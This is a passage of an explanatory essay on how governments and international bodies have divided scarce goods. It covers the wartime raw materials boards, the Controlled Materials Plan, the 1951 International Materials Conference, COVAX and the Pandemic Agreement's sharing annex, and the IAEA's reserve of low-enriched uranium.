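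The board worked around this by getting the departments' consent first. Commodity officers drafted each recommendation, and officials from the departments that would have to act on it met in a weekly committee to deal with objections. By the time a recommendation reached Batt and Baillieu, the departments had usually agreed to it. Each side then sent the decision to its own departments and checked that they acted. The board had no money and could not buy, sell or store anything, but the departments could buy materials abroad, license imports and exports, and restrict what factories used.

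Britain and the United States controlled most of the Allied merchant fleet, directly or indirectly, so a buyer who ignored an allocation had trouble getting the goods home. According to Hall and Wrigley, this prevented serious leaks in the hide trade during the war, and the leaks grew steadily once the war ended and the ships were released from control. Some buyers escaped control even in wartime. For two years Mexico bought nearly all the hides that Colombia could export by bidding above the British and American price ceilings.

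The board issued 457 decisions on about 50 materials. Baillieu claimed in mid-1943 that the governments had carried out all of its recommendations. Hall and Wrigley think that some lapsed, partly because they were vague about who should act. Hall worked mainly from British records and plainly admired the board, but he also cites the official history of the War Production Board, which describes the working relationships as "reasonably satisfactory".

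### How the allies divided tin

Japan's conquests deprived the Allies of the tin mines of Southeast Asia and the smelters that refined their ore. Bolivia, Nigeria and the Belgian Congo still mined tin, but the remaining smelters, in Britain and the Congo, could refine only about half of what the Allies needed. In January 1942, weeks before the board's first formal meeting, its staff decided that the United States should finish building its smelter at Texas City.

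The board also told both countries to use less tin, for example by thinning the coating on tinplate and replacing some tin solder with silver. In August 1942 it divided the supply for a year, mostly by assigning whole sources to one country or another.

| Recipient | Tin assigned for the year |
|---|---|
| United States | Bolivia's output above Britain's 18,500 tons; supplies from Mexico, Alaska and the French Cameroons; part of the Belgian Congo's output |
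| United Kingdom | 18,500 tons from Bolivia; its own mines; export surpluses from Nigeria, other African sources and Portugal |
| Soviet Union | 9,000 tons from Britain; China's export surplus |
| Canada | Its own output; 1,250 tons from the Belgian Congo |
| New Zealand | 450 tons from Australia |

Assigning whole sources meant that officials did not have to forecast the output of every mine. Only Bolivia produced enough for the board to split its output regularly. Britain received a fixed tonnage from Bolivia and the United States took the rest, so the American supply rose or fell with Bolivian output.

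Texas City still did not have enough high-grade ore. Most of Bolivia's best ore came from one company, Patino, which had contracted to supply a British smelting firm until 1950. The board held that its decisions overrode private contracts, but it had no power in Bolivia. Patino agreed to divert some ore only if the contract stayed intact and the British firm lost nothing.

The board authorised the diversion in 1943, but no ore moved that year. In 1944 the United States received ore from Patino containing 8,000 tons of tin, while Britain received ore containing 9,039 tons. Negotiations over an equal split for 1945 lasted until April of that year, and some of the American half did not leave Bolivia until 1946. Although both governments wanted the ore to move, a single contract in a third country delayed it for months.

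### Bargains and base years

Cutting each country's supply by the same percentage was rarely fair. Britain had been at war longer than the United States, had already reduced civilian consumption further, and imported nearly all its raw materials. The officials therefore usually had to bargain over how to divide a shortage.

For example, in the year from April 1943, the Soviet Union had a fixed claim to 8 million pounds of shellac, a natural resin, which left 42 million for everyone else. Britain and the Commonwealth asked for 8 million. The Americans said they needed at least 15 million but could use 40 million, which together with the British request would have exceeded the remaining supply by 6 million. The British proposed the midpoint of the American range, 27.5 million, the Americans countered with 30 million, and the British accepted. This left 4 million pounds to spare. The board recorded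 the agreement as a ratio of 3.75 to 1 between the American and British shares.

Hall and Wrigley observe that negotiations often ended with a split close to the ratio of the two countries' populations and industrial strength, whatever the officials had first argued. Officials could easily appeal to fairness, and neither side could prove that its factories should get much more.

For hides, the board tried twice to work from each country's stated needs and satisfied neither country. It then used each country's first full calendar year of war as its base year, 1940 for Britain and 1942 for the United States. Using 1940 for both would have compared a country at war with one at peace. The number of hides that tanners had begun to process in those years gave a ratio of 3.5 to 1 in favour of the United States.

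This ratio applied to all hides, including those from each country's own cattle, so the board subtracted each country's domestic supply from its share before dividing imports. As a result, Britain could make 55% of the purchases of foreign cattle hides in November 1943, although its share of the total was about 22%.

The board had more trouble with stocks and never agreed on a proper level for them. The United States kept about a year's supply of some imported ores, while British stocks rarely exceeded six months. In mid-1942 Britain asked the board to use mica allocations to even out the two countries' stocks. The board did not begin to do so until the second quarter of 1943, and then only for some grades.

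### Military and civilian claims

The raw materials board had no fixed order of priority between military and civilian uses. Each government did much of the ranking itself before submitting its figures. Officials agreed that some uses mattered more than others but often had to argue about which.

In June 1942 Roosevelt and Churchill gave the Combined Production and Resources Board the wider job of merging the two countries' production programmes, taking account of military strategy, shipping and essential civilian needs. According to Hall and Wrigley, the board could not begin this task because the War Production Board failed to win the cooperation of the American armed services.

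The US military services thought the decision was theirs. In August 1942 Admiral Ernest King, the head of the US Navy, told the Treasury Secretary over lunch that the military chiefs had "complete authority" to tell Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board, what to order. The Treasury Secretary's note is in FRASER (1942), an archive run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

Military demand affected civilians in both countries. The US government decided in September 1942 to ration petrol nationwide, and rationed shoes, meat and processed foods the following spring, according to ibiblio's *Regulating the Flow of Materials*. The production board turned to civilian supply, setting up committees on medical supplies, textiles and tyres and helping to plan supplies for countries that Allied armies had liberated.

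Military claims came first largely because the armed services were strong enough to insist on it. They had a good case in 1942, when the war was going badly. But a rule that puts military needs first gives little guidance unless someone outside the services can question what they ask for.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

A promise of American copper meant little to an ally if American firms and agencies could order more copper than the mills produced. Until 1943 the United States relied heavily on priority ratings, which determined whose order a mill filled first but did not keep the number of highly rated orders within the available supply. Under a later scheme, the Production Requirements Plan, each manufacturer applied separately for its materials. Time reported that its own red tape had crippled the scheme. In the autumn of 1942 Ferdinand Eberstadt, the War Production Board's new planner,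 took six weeks to produce a replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan.

The plan covered steel, copper and aluminium. It began partial operation in April 1943 and full operation in July, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *interrelated methods distribution materials and fabricated parts* (1943). It worked in three steps:

1. Fourteen claimant agencies estimated their needs. They included the War and Navy Departments, the Office of Civilian Supply and the Office of Lend-Lease Administration, which put forward the needs of allies.
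2. Each quarter the War Production Board divided the expected supply among the agencies.
3. Each agency divided its allotment among its main contractors and their suppliers.

Central accounts ensured that no agency could overdraw its allotment, as the War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* explains.

Suppose the mills can deliver 100,000 tons of copper in a quarter. The Army wants 60,000 tons, the Navy 30,000, civilian industry 25,000 and the allies 15,000, a total of 130,000. If military orders have the highest ratings, the Army and Navy take 90,000 tons. Civilian industry and the allies are left with 10,000 of the 40,000 they wanted, and a new Army order could take even that. Under the plan, the War Production Board might allot 48,000 tons to the Army, 24,000 to the Navy, 16,000 to civilian industry and 12,000 to the allies. The Army could still choose between tanks and lorries,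 but it could not use the allies' 12,000 tons.

In April 1943 a New Zealand minister explained the plan to the country's manufacturers and importers and described New Zealand as a claimant on American production, according to Papers Past's *Raw Materials*. Claimants depended on American officials, who set their allotments every quarter. Allied governments also needed Lend-Lease money and an export licence before American material could leave the United States. But an allotment reserved a definite quantity of metal for them, which a priority rating could not do.

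The plan kept the government's promises within the supply of metal. Its effect on American arms production is less clear. Historians have often credited it with the surge, but output had already risen steeply in 1942, so that claim probably goes too far. The United States brought the plan back in 1951 for the Korean War.

### Allies outside the boards

Only two governments ran the munitions pool, though about forty claimants drew on it. Canada had the strongest case for a seat, since it supplied 95% of the Allies' nickel and had a large surplus of weapons. Its munitions minister, C. D. Howe, did not object to the raw materials board at first. He told Batt that "two man direction could only be improved by making it one-man direction". Canada already shared materials with the United States through a separate joint committee.

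The Canadian government was nevertheless unhappy that nobody had consulted it, and by the autumn it regarded membership of the newer boards as a matter of principle. Canada joined the production board in November 1942 and the food board a year later. The United States would not admit Canada to the munitions board because it feared that other countries would ask to join too. Canada then set up its own board in Ottawa and assigned its own weapons.

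Countries with less to offer had fewer choices. Australia wanted to bid for weapons directly in Washington but had to send most of its requests through London. In June 1942 T. V. Soong, China's foreign minister, sought assurance about the next month's weapons. Burns (1942), who ran the Washington board's staff, reports in *Major General J. H. Burns to Mr. Harry L. Hopkins* that he told Soong the board had not decided to stop China's supplies and would not do so without Hopkins's approval. Soong also asked that factories keep making the goods already in production for China, but Burns had no authority to promise that.

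The Soviet Union, by contrast, received fixed annual quantities, which the Western allies treated as a first claim on supplies, and gave almost no information about how it used them. Britain had no such guarantee, but it shared its figures and had officials working in the same buildings as the Americans. Hall and Wrigley conclude that Britain did better this way, because the United States gave more than it could have pledged in advance. That may be true of Britain, but China, which had neither fixed quantities nor a seat on the board, would probably have preferred the Soviet terms.

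### The International Materials Conference

Raw materials became scarce again after the Korean War began in June 1950, and the shortage worsened when Chinese troops entered the fighting later that year. The main cause this time was rising demand, as governments rearmed and built up stocks. Many governments asked for international coordination, according to *International Materials Conference* (1951), a summary in the journal *International Organization*.

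The first dispute was over who would sit on the Central Group, the steering body. Norway's ambassador told the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, that Norway preferred to limit it to the United States, Britain and France (Truman Library, *Raw Materials Organization*, 1951). Other countries wanted seats. In February 1951 Acheson warned the British and French ambassadors that the quarrel threatened the whole venture, although he thought the group itself "really unimportant" (Truman Library, *Representation on Central Group*, 1951).

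The Central Group eventually consisted of eight countries, including Brazil and India, and two regional organisations. Seven commodity committees did the main work, each with about a dozen leading producers and consumers. In all, 27 countries took part, according to Papers Past's *The International Materials Conference*. Smaller countries thus had a direct say in the materials that mattered to them, which few had had during the Second World War.

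The committees generally put defence needs first. They then divided the remaining supply according to each country's civilian consumption in a base period, with adjustments for special cases. In its simplest form the calculation is:

- Civilian rate = (total supply − all defence needs) ÷ all base-period civilian use.
- Entitlement = the country's defence needs + (civilian rate × its base-period civilian use).

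Suppose countries A, B and C share 100 units of copper, all of which went to civilian industry in the base period. Supply has not fallen, but A and B are now rearming and together need 20 units for defence. That leaves 80 units for civilian industry, so each country's civilian industry receives 80% of what it used before.

| Units of copper | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-period civilian use | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
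| Defence needs | 16 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Civilian share | 40 | 24 | 16 | 80 |
| Entitlement | 56 | 28 | 16 | 100 |

C loses a fifth of its copper although no mine has closed, and A gets more than before. If C depends on A for its defence, it may accept the loss as its contribution. The calculation also gives governments a reason to exaggerate their defence needs. If A describes another 5 units of ordinary demand as defence, the civilian rate falls to 75% and A's entitlement rises to 58.5 units, while B loses 1.5 units and C loses 1. Use in the base period is on record, but governments tend to keep the details of their military needs secret.

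According to a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1952), the committees were still allocating copper, sulphur, tungsten, molybdenum, nickel and cobalt in November 1952. Supplies of zinc and newsprint had improved, the same answer said. The committees also tried to limit stockpiling, which took metal away from current users. The committee for copper, lead and zinc recommended against stockpiling for early 1952, according to AIME's *Reporter* (1952).

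The Conference could only make recommendations, and it had no wartime control of shipping to back them up. Australia refused an American request to allocate wool. The British government said in the parliamentary answer that many members had adopted controls to reduce consumption, but this is weaker evidence of compliance than figures for what each country used.

Some of the most important bargaining took place outside the seven committees, none of which dealt with steel. Britain wanted steel from the United States, which wanted aluminium in return. According to a record of the talks published by the Office of the Historian, Manly Fleischmann, who ran the American allocation programme, told the British that their aluminium offer was too small to justify anything close to the amount of steel they had requested. The British agreed to see whether they could raise the offer to 5,000 tons a quarter.

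### The power of the largest supplier

Britain had something to offer on raw materials in 1942, because the United States depended on the Commonwealth for much of its mica, jute, chromium and other materials. In one of the first joint decisions, the Americans promised Britain 15 million pounds of manila hemp, and British East Africa was to supply 235 million pounds of sisal, another rope fibre, to the United States and Canada. Each country would have suffered if the other had stopped cooperating.

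Britain had less to bargain with over weapons. Hall and Wrigley describe a "natural tendency" in Washington during 1942 to put the US Army's needs first, and undelivered British orders piled up. The board still placed some limits on the Americans. According to a paper published by the Office of the Historian, the US military chiefs wanted to abolish it in 1945, partly because its British members could object when the United States assigned its own weapons to other countries. In *President Truman to Prime Minister Churchill*, Truman gave the more tactful reason that weapons were now plentiful enough.

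Rubber carried a longer-term risk because the wartime allies had agreed to build the new synthetic rubber plants only in North America. International allocation of rubber continued after the war, and other countries counted on American supplies. The US government then lifted its domestic controls, American consumption rose sharply, and in the third quarter of 1946 the government stopped selling its main type of synthetic rubber abroad. Importers avoided a worse shortage because supplies of natural rubber from Malaya were recovering faster than expected.

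The wartime boards had rested on the President's emergency powers, and Congress had no direct part in them. The International Materials Conference faced more opposition because it limited what American civilian industry could use while most of the economy was still at peace. Critics in Congress objected to an international body restricting American consumption. The State Department's stated aims in April 1951 included exporting enough to meet other countries' minimum civilian needs and securing adequate supplies for the United States, according to the Office of the Historian's *Extract From Department of State “Bulletin” April 23, 1951* (1951).

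In 1952 Congress amended the Defense Production Act, which is still the basis for American priority orders. The United States could stay in the Conference, but the government could not agree to limit total American consumption of a material unless American users could buy whatever other members left unused. Supplies improved and the Conference closed in 1953, before a severe shortage tested how much Congress would let American industry give up.

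## Vaccines: COVAX and the Pandemic Agreement

The COVID-19 pandemic caused a severe shortage of a kind the International Materials Conference never faced. When the first vaccines became available in December 2020, nearly every country wanted them at once. Four organisations had already prepared a scheme called COVAX to divide them fairly. They were the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations children's agency UNICEF, the vaccine research fund CEPI, and Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries.

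COVAX aimed to deliver two billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half of that. Richer countries had bought first, and COVAX's main early supplier could not export for most of the year. By the time COVAX closed at the end of 2023, it had shipped almost two billion doses, many of them after the shortage was over.

Governments have since tried to secure a firmer claim to vaccines for the next pandemic. Under the Pandemic Agreement of 2025, states would share samples of dangerous viruses and bacteria, and manufacturers would set aside part of their output in return. Negotiators are still working on the rules for that exchange.

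### A pool with two kinds of member

COVAX pooled its members' vaccine orders, and Gavi used them to sign contracts with several manufacturers before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Members had a claim on whichever vaccines succeeded, while a country that bought alone risked backing one that failed. The early contracts also gave manufacturers a reason to expand their factories before regulators had approved any vaccine. Some writers on AI have proposed a similar fund for compute.

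Richer members paid for their own doses. According to Gavi, they could order enough for 10% to 50% of their people, but COVAX would offer every member enough for 20% before any member received more. Donors paid for doses for 92 poorer countries through a separate fund, the Advance Market Commitment. The Pulitzer Center reported that countries with 64% of the world's population had signed up by September 2020, but not the United States or China. Membership later reached 193 countries, according to RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025), an independent review that the four founders commissioned.

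The schemes for oil and metals based each country's share largely on its past use. Nobody had ever used a COVID-19 vaccine, so COVAX had no base period to look back to. WHO (2020) proposed to go by population at first and by need later:

1. In the first phase, every member receives doses in proportion to its population. The first deliveries cover 3% of its people, enough for health and care workers in most countries. More follow until it reaches 20%, which would include most of the elderly and those with dangerous conditions.
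2. In the second phase, if vaccines are still very scarce, countries at greater risk receive further doses faster.

WHO divided risk into threat and vulnerability. Threat meant how fast the virus was spreading, measured by how many people each infected person infected, with a small adjustment for the influenza season. Vulnerability meant the weakness of a country's health system, measured by an index of health coverage and by hospital occupancy.

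Vaccine allocation started with population for two reasons. The virus was everywhere, and nobody could predict where it would be worst when a vaccine arrived. WHO also expected more governments to join if they knew in advance roughly how much vaccine they would get.

Officials from WHO and Gavi drafted each COVAX allocation, and a group of independent experts checked it. Gavi then carried it out, and UNICEF and the Pan American Health Organization helped buy the doses. Member governments had no vote on individual allocations, but they decided whom to vaccinate at home. Before the next shipment, WHO wanted them to report how many doses they had used, so that vaccine would not sit in storage while another country needed it.

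### How a population rule and a risk rule differ

Suppose three countries share enough vaccine for 10 million people. A and B have 40 million inhabitants each, and C has 20 million. The outbreak is mild in A, worse in B and severe in C, where the hospitals are full. The two rules are:

- Population rule: entitlement = supply × (the country's population ÷ all members' population).
- Risk rule: entitlement = supply × (the country's weighted population ÷ all members' weighted population), where weighted population = population × risk weight.

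WHO's plan did not set numerical weights, so the ones in this table are invented.

| Millions of people | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Risk weight | 1 | 2 | 4 | |
| Weighted population | 40 | 80 | 80 | 200 |
| Vaccine under the population rule | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Vaccine under the risk rule | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Under the population rule, each country can vaccinate 10% of its people. Under the risk rule, A can vaccinate 5%, B 10% and C 20%. B's entitlement is the same under both rules because its weight equals the group's average.

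COVAX sent its first shipment in February 2021 to Ghana, which had 30 million people, 86,000 recorded cases and 700 deaths. *Expert Views on COVAX and Equitable Global Access to COVID-19 Vaccines* compares Ghana with Peru, which had 32 million people, 1.4 million cases and at least 48,000 deaths. The population rule treats the two countries almost alike, but it is hard to believe that they needed vaccine equally.

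But a risk rule depends on good statistics. WHO's measure of threat used reported cases, so a country that tested little would look safer than it was. WHO left death rates out of the formula because countries recorded them inconsistently. It also said experts would have to interpret the figures, which would leave more room for argument than a population count. Under a risk rule, a government that had kept infections low through long and costly lockdowns would have received its doses last. Because the scheme needed nearly every country to join, it was probably better to begin with the cruder population rule.

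### Rich countries bought first

Most rich countries joined COVAX but, rather than rely on it, signed their own contracts with manufacturers, often called bilateral deals. High-income countries, with 14% of the world's population, reserved more than half of the doses, according to an analysis cited in *A new definition for global bioethics*. RTI International found that by the time the first low-income country had vaccines, 88% of high-income countries and 30% of lower-middle-income ones had started vaccinating.

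Countries administered more than 700 million vaccine doses in the first four months. WHO figures in *The Race for Global Equitable Access to COVID-19 Vaccines* show that 87% of them went to high-income and upper-middle-income countries and 0.2% to low-income ones. COVAX had expected to deliver up to 100 million doses by the end of March 2021 but delivered 38 million.

COVAX relied on the Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence, for much of its early supply. In March 2021, as infections in India rose steeply, the Indian government halted most vaccine exports. The institute did not resume deliveries to COVAX until late November.

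Close partners also blocked exports to one another. In the same month, Italy used a new European Union rule to stop a shipment of 250,000 AstraZeneca doses to Australia, saying that Europe was short of vaccine and Australia was not a vulnerable country.

By the end of 2021 COVAX had delivered 957 million doses, less than 10% of those given worldwide, according to *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity*. Its contracts required it to reserve about a fifth of these for high-income members. Low-income countries had received only 73 million of the 9.72 billion doses given worldwide by then. High-income countries had vaccinated 75% to 80% of their people, compared with less than 10% in low-income countries.

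COVAX divided its own doses much more evenly than this. The first independent evaluation, *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023), covered 2020 and 2021. A summary by 3ie, which supported the work, describes COVAX's supply as broadly equitable but the resulting vaccination rates as inequitable. The formula applied to too few doses to change the overall distribution. WHO's *Achieving 70% COVID-19 Immunization Coverage by Mid-2022* reports that the experts who checked the allocations had reviewed only 730 million doses, out of about 8 billion given worldwide.

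### Changing the rule midway

The population rule ignored vaccines a country had bought for itself. Gavi's *Annex B* (2021), a paper for its board, explains that officials had designed the allocation before they knew how many countries would make their own deals. They proposed that, from the last quarter of 2021, COVAX should consider each member's total vaccination coverage, to favour those that depended on COVAX.

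In the example, suppose A has already bought enough vaccine for 16 million people, B has bought enough for 2 million and C has bought none. The population rule would still give A enough for another 4 million, raising its coverage to 50%, while B would reach 15% and C 10%. If COVAX instead supplied the least-covered countries first, B would receive enough for 6 million and C enough for 4 million, bringing both to 20%, while A would receive nothing and stay at 40%.

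A rule that counts private purchases is fairer to the people of B and C. But A might have paid for its place in the pool, and it would have less reason to join the next one if it expected the same treatment. The rule works best when a country cannot withdraw its money in response.

COVAX had less control over donated doses, which made up more than half of its shipments in 2021, according to RTI International. The original plan did not include donations, but they became a source of doses when it was clear that COVAX's own contracts would deliver too late. Many donors earmarked their doses for particular countries, and the allocation experts objected that this made fair sharing harder.

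Legal risk also limited whom COVAX could reach. COVAX put 5% of the money for poorer countries into a reserve for people whom governments might not reach, such as refugees. By the end of August 2021, the reserve had received four applications and approved one. Manufacturers wanted protection from lawsuits over side effects, and only three had agreed to drop this demand for aid agencies. Most of COVAX's vaccines were therefore unusable in active war zones where only those agencies could work.

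### From shortage to surplus

Vaccines became plentiful in early 2022, about when the second phase began, so COVAX never used the risk rule to divide a severe shortage. Poor forecasts of what countries could use still hampered the second phase, and in August COVAX switched to supplying doses as countries requested them.

COVAX now had too many doses on order, so it cut its firm orders from 2.2 billion to 1.4 billion. It kept accepting donations, partly to stay on good terms with donors. Some people RTI International interviewed wondered whether manufacturers would trust a similar buyer in another pandemic.

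COVAX had shipped 1.98 billion doses by the end of 2023. It had bought 1.05 billion of them, and donors had given 926 million. Yet only 36.1% of people in low-income countries had received a first dose. In the 92 subsidised countries, which include India and Indonesia, 57% of people had completed the initial course.

Coverage was still so low for reasons other than a shortage of vaccine. Many countries lacked cold storage and health workers, and there was no money to deliver the vaccines when the first doses arrived. Some people distrusted the vaccines, and demand fell as the emergency passed. In early 2022 COVAX's partners began intensive work in 34 countries that had vaccinated less than 10% of their people. Coverage in that group rose from 3% to 28% by May 2023, so practical help seems to have made a considerable difference, though better supply must have contributed too.

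### Why COVAX fell short in 2021

One explanation is that the money came too late. Rich countries could sign contracts in 2020 with their own funds, while Gavi had to wait for donors. More than half of the supply Gavi secured was in options, which gave it the right but not the obligation to buy later. RTI International found that Gavi chose options partly to avoid promising money it had not yet received. A manufacturer that is short of vaccine has a reason to fill firm orders first.

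Lack of money is a weaker explanation for COVAX's vaccine shortage in the second half of 2021, because donors pledged $6.3 billion at one event that year and $2.4 billion at another.

*COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* identifies bilateral deals as the most important cause. But early orders from rich countries also helped pay for development and new factories, and in principle everyone could have gained from the extra output. *Expert Views on COVAX* accepts this for the early stages but argues that once manufacturing became the bottleneck, each dose one country secured left one fewer for the others.

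RTI International calls COVAX's dependence on a single source the primary reason for its limited supply before 2022. COVAX had ten vaccine candidates in its portfolio, seven of them approved by mid-July 2021, but the doses it could get early that year came largely from one company in one country. When that country's government halted exports, it held up much of the programme. The halt would have done far less damage if several countries had been supplying COVAX in equal amounts.

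Another explanation is patents, which *Shared health governance, mutual collective accountability, and transparency in COVAX* argues manufacturers used to limit supply. In October 2020, India and South Africa proposed that governments suspend patent rights on COVID-19 vaccines. More than 100 countries eventually supported the proposal, but COVAX took no position. A suspension might eventually have brought in more producers, but it probably would not have solved the shortage of early 2021, because new factories also need equipment and know-how.

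Most of these problems arose because COVAX could not make anyone deliver. *The devil's in the detail* reports that manufacturers broke promises to COVAX and served customers who paid more. It cites the Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations, which blames the lack of binding contract terms that would have put public health first. No international agreement limited how much vaccine a rich country could reserve.

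Better contracts could have helped with the manufacturers, but much less with the Indian government, which stopped exports while its own hospitals were running out of oxygen. Probably no contract or treaty would have made it send vaccine abroad that spring. For a scheme of this kind, spreading purchases across several countries may be better protection than a stronger promise from one.

### How many lives it saved

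An interviewee from inside COVAX, quoted in *Shared health governance*, said that it "has not been a big success", with 950 million doses against a target of 2 billion. That is a fair judgement on 2021, but the poorest countries depended on the scheme. COVAX supplied 74% of all the doses that low-income countries received, according to RTI International, and many of these countries had neither the money nor the bargaining power to secure doses from manufacturers on their own.

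COVAX's vaccines averted 2.7 million deaths in the 92 subsidised countries by the end of 2022, according to Imperial College London modelling reported by Health Policy Watch. In low-income countries, they accounted for three-quarters of the deaths averted by vaccines. The scheme itself would have saved fewer lives than this if some of these countries could have got other vaccines in time, which is more plausible for India than for South Sudan.

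Researchers have also estimated how many deaths fairer sharing would have prevented. Watson and colleagues, also at Imperial College, calculated in 2022 that vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries during the first year if each had reached COVAX's 20% target by the end of 2021. In the same year, Moore and colleagues estimated that full vaccine sharing among all countries would have led to 1.3 million fewer deaths by the end of 2021. The exact numbers are uncertain because they depend on assumptions about how people in rich countries would have behaved with fewer vaccines, but both studies suggest that fairer sharing would have saved many lives.

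### Virus samples in exchange for vaccines

The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states meet, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding. Article 12 deals with sharing, starting with virus samples and genetic sequences, which poorer countries can provide. A manufacturer needs one or the other to make a vaccine, and a new virus may appear anywhere. The Peninsula reported that during the negotiations developing countries worried they would hand over both and then be unable to get the resulting vaccines.

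Under the planned Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) exchange, states would quickly share samples and genetic data from pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Manufacturers that join would make 20% of their output of vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least half of this, or 10% of output, and WHO could buy the rest at an affordable price. South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, notes that the amount for sale would depend on a manufacturer's type and capacity. Indonesia has proposed defining an affordable price as the verified cost of production plus a limited margin.

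The obligation applies to output as it leaves the factory, which is the main improvement on COVAX. A manufacturer that produces 100 million doses in a month would donate at least 10 million that month and offer WHO up to 10 million more. It could sell the other 80 million to any buyer. For the donated doses, at least, WHO would not have to raise money before a vaccine exists or compete for a place in the queue.

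As a rough guide to scale, a fifth of the 9.72 billion doses that countries had administered by December 2021 is 1.94 billion, almost exactly COVAX's original target. The donated tenth alone, 972 million, would have slightly exceeded what COVAX delivered from all sources. Reaching these totals would have required every manufacturer in the world to join, which is unlikely.

The exchange also does little about export bans. A contract between WHO and a manufacturer does not by itself prevent the manufacturer's government from blocking exports. If most of the participating factories were in one country, WHO could face the same problem COVAX did in 2021.

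The fixed share was one of developing countries' main demands, and negotiators accepted it in April 2025. Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025) reports that the final dispute was over technology transfer, which means helping factories elsewhere make the same products. Some countries wanted this to be strictly voluntary, while others wanted stronger obligations. The member states left the detailed rules for the exchange to a later annex.

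### The unfinished annex

The negotiators missed their first deadline, and on 22 May 2026 the World Health Assembly gave them another year, as Buder reports for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation (Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*).

Countries disagree most about when a user of samples or data becomes legally bound to give something back. In December 2025 more than 80 states, many of them African, proposed standard contracts that would impose enforceable duties on users from the moment of access. The European Union and other industrialised countries objected to imposing the full duties on everyone from the earliest stage of research. They argued that this could slow research, burden small companies and encourage users to get their samples and data elsewhere.

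Both sides have a point. A company has little reason to promise vaccines once it has what it needs, so it has to commit before it gets access. But genetic data are easy to copy. If a sequence is also in an open database, a company can get it without signing the contract, and the states that shared the sample lose their leverage.

Two proposals were under discussion in July 2026. Under the African countries' proposal, states would keep control of their samples and raw data and give access through a network of national and regional institutions. The European proposal would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with different levels of access. Buder notes that the two have much in common. Both include binding contracts and a laboratory network coordinated by WHO. They would also give each sample a permanent identifier, linked to any genetic data derived from it, so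 that others could trace the sample's origin and recipients.

Progress since then has been slow. In September negotiators were still discussing how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential, including how to treat influenza viruses, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). After two weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefit sharing. But nine rounds since July 2025 had not produced an agreement, and News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) lists three more for January, February and March. In WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments repeated that they would finish in time for the Assembly in May 2027. Countries cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement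 itself until the Assembly adopts the annex.

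## Reactor fuel: supply guarantees for states that accept inspection

Most countries with nuclear power stations buy their enriched uranium abroad, and some worry that a foreign government will cut them off during a political dispute. Buyers of reactor fuel have some protection against this, whereas COVAX had none against an export ban. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a separate body from the oil agency, keeps a reserve of enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for states that cannot buy it elsewhere. To qualify, a state must have accepted safeguards (accounting and inspections that check whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to weapons), and the inspectors must have found no diversion.

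This is the clearest existing case of emergency supply that depends on verification, and some proposals for AI chips copy it. Russia and the United States also hold reserves with similar conditions. No country appears to have drawn on any of the three reserves.

### What buyers and suppliers are afraid of

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Reactor fuel generally needs 2% to 5%. Enrichment plants raise the proportion by spinning uranium gas through long lines of centrifuges, according to *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The product is called low-enriched uranium. According to former IAEA official Rauf (2015), 30 countries used nuclear power in 2015, but commercial enrichment took place only in China, France, Russia, the United States and the European plants of one company, Urenco.

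India's experience shows why a buyer might worry about losing its supply. The United States agreed in 1963 to supply fuel for the reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1978 Congress restricted nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. American deliveries then ended, and France took over as supplier. Congress had an obvious reason to act, but India had already built its reactors when the conditions for supplying them changed.

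A country can protect itself against a fuel cut-off by building its own enrichment plant. This worries suppliers because, as Harvey points out in *From Theory to Reality*, the same plant can make highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons with fairly small modifications. Enrichment is expensive and technically difficult, so a country with one or two reactors has little commercial reason to attempt it. But it can cite fear of a cut-off to justify a plant, whatever its real intentions. If suppliers can remove that fear, the country loses this justification.

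### From Atoms for Peace to a fuel bank

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that governments give uranium to an international agency, which would store it and allocate it for peaceful uses. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but suppliers kept selling directly to their customers and the common store never developed.

The bargain behind the speech, nuclear supplies in return for inspection, lasted much better. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made a version of it law. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

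The idea of a fuel bank returned in 2003, when the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, called for a new approach to enrichment. About a dozen proposals followed within four years. According to The Hindu, fear that Iran was using its enrichment programme as a cover for weapons spurred them. In 2007 ElBaradei suggested three layers of protection, which the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011) describes. A state would rely first on the ordinary market, then on promises by other suppliers and their governments, and finally on a physical reserve.

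Donors funded the reserve. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if governments added $100 million. The United States, the European Union, Kuwait, Norway and the United Arab Emirates had pledged that much by 2009, and the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, approved the reserve in December 2010. The donations should cover about 20 years of operation, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA fuel bank begins operation*.

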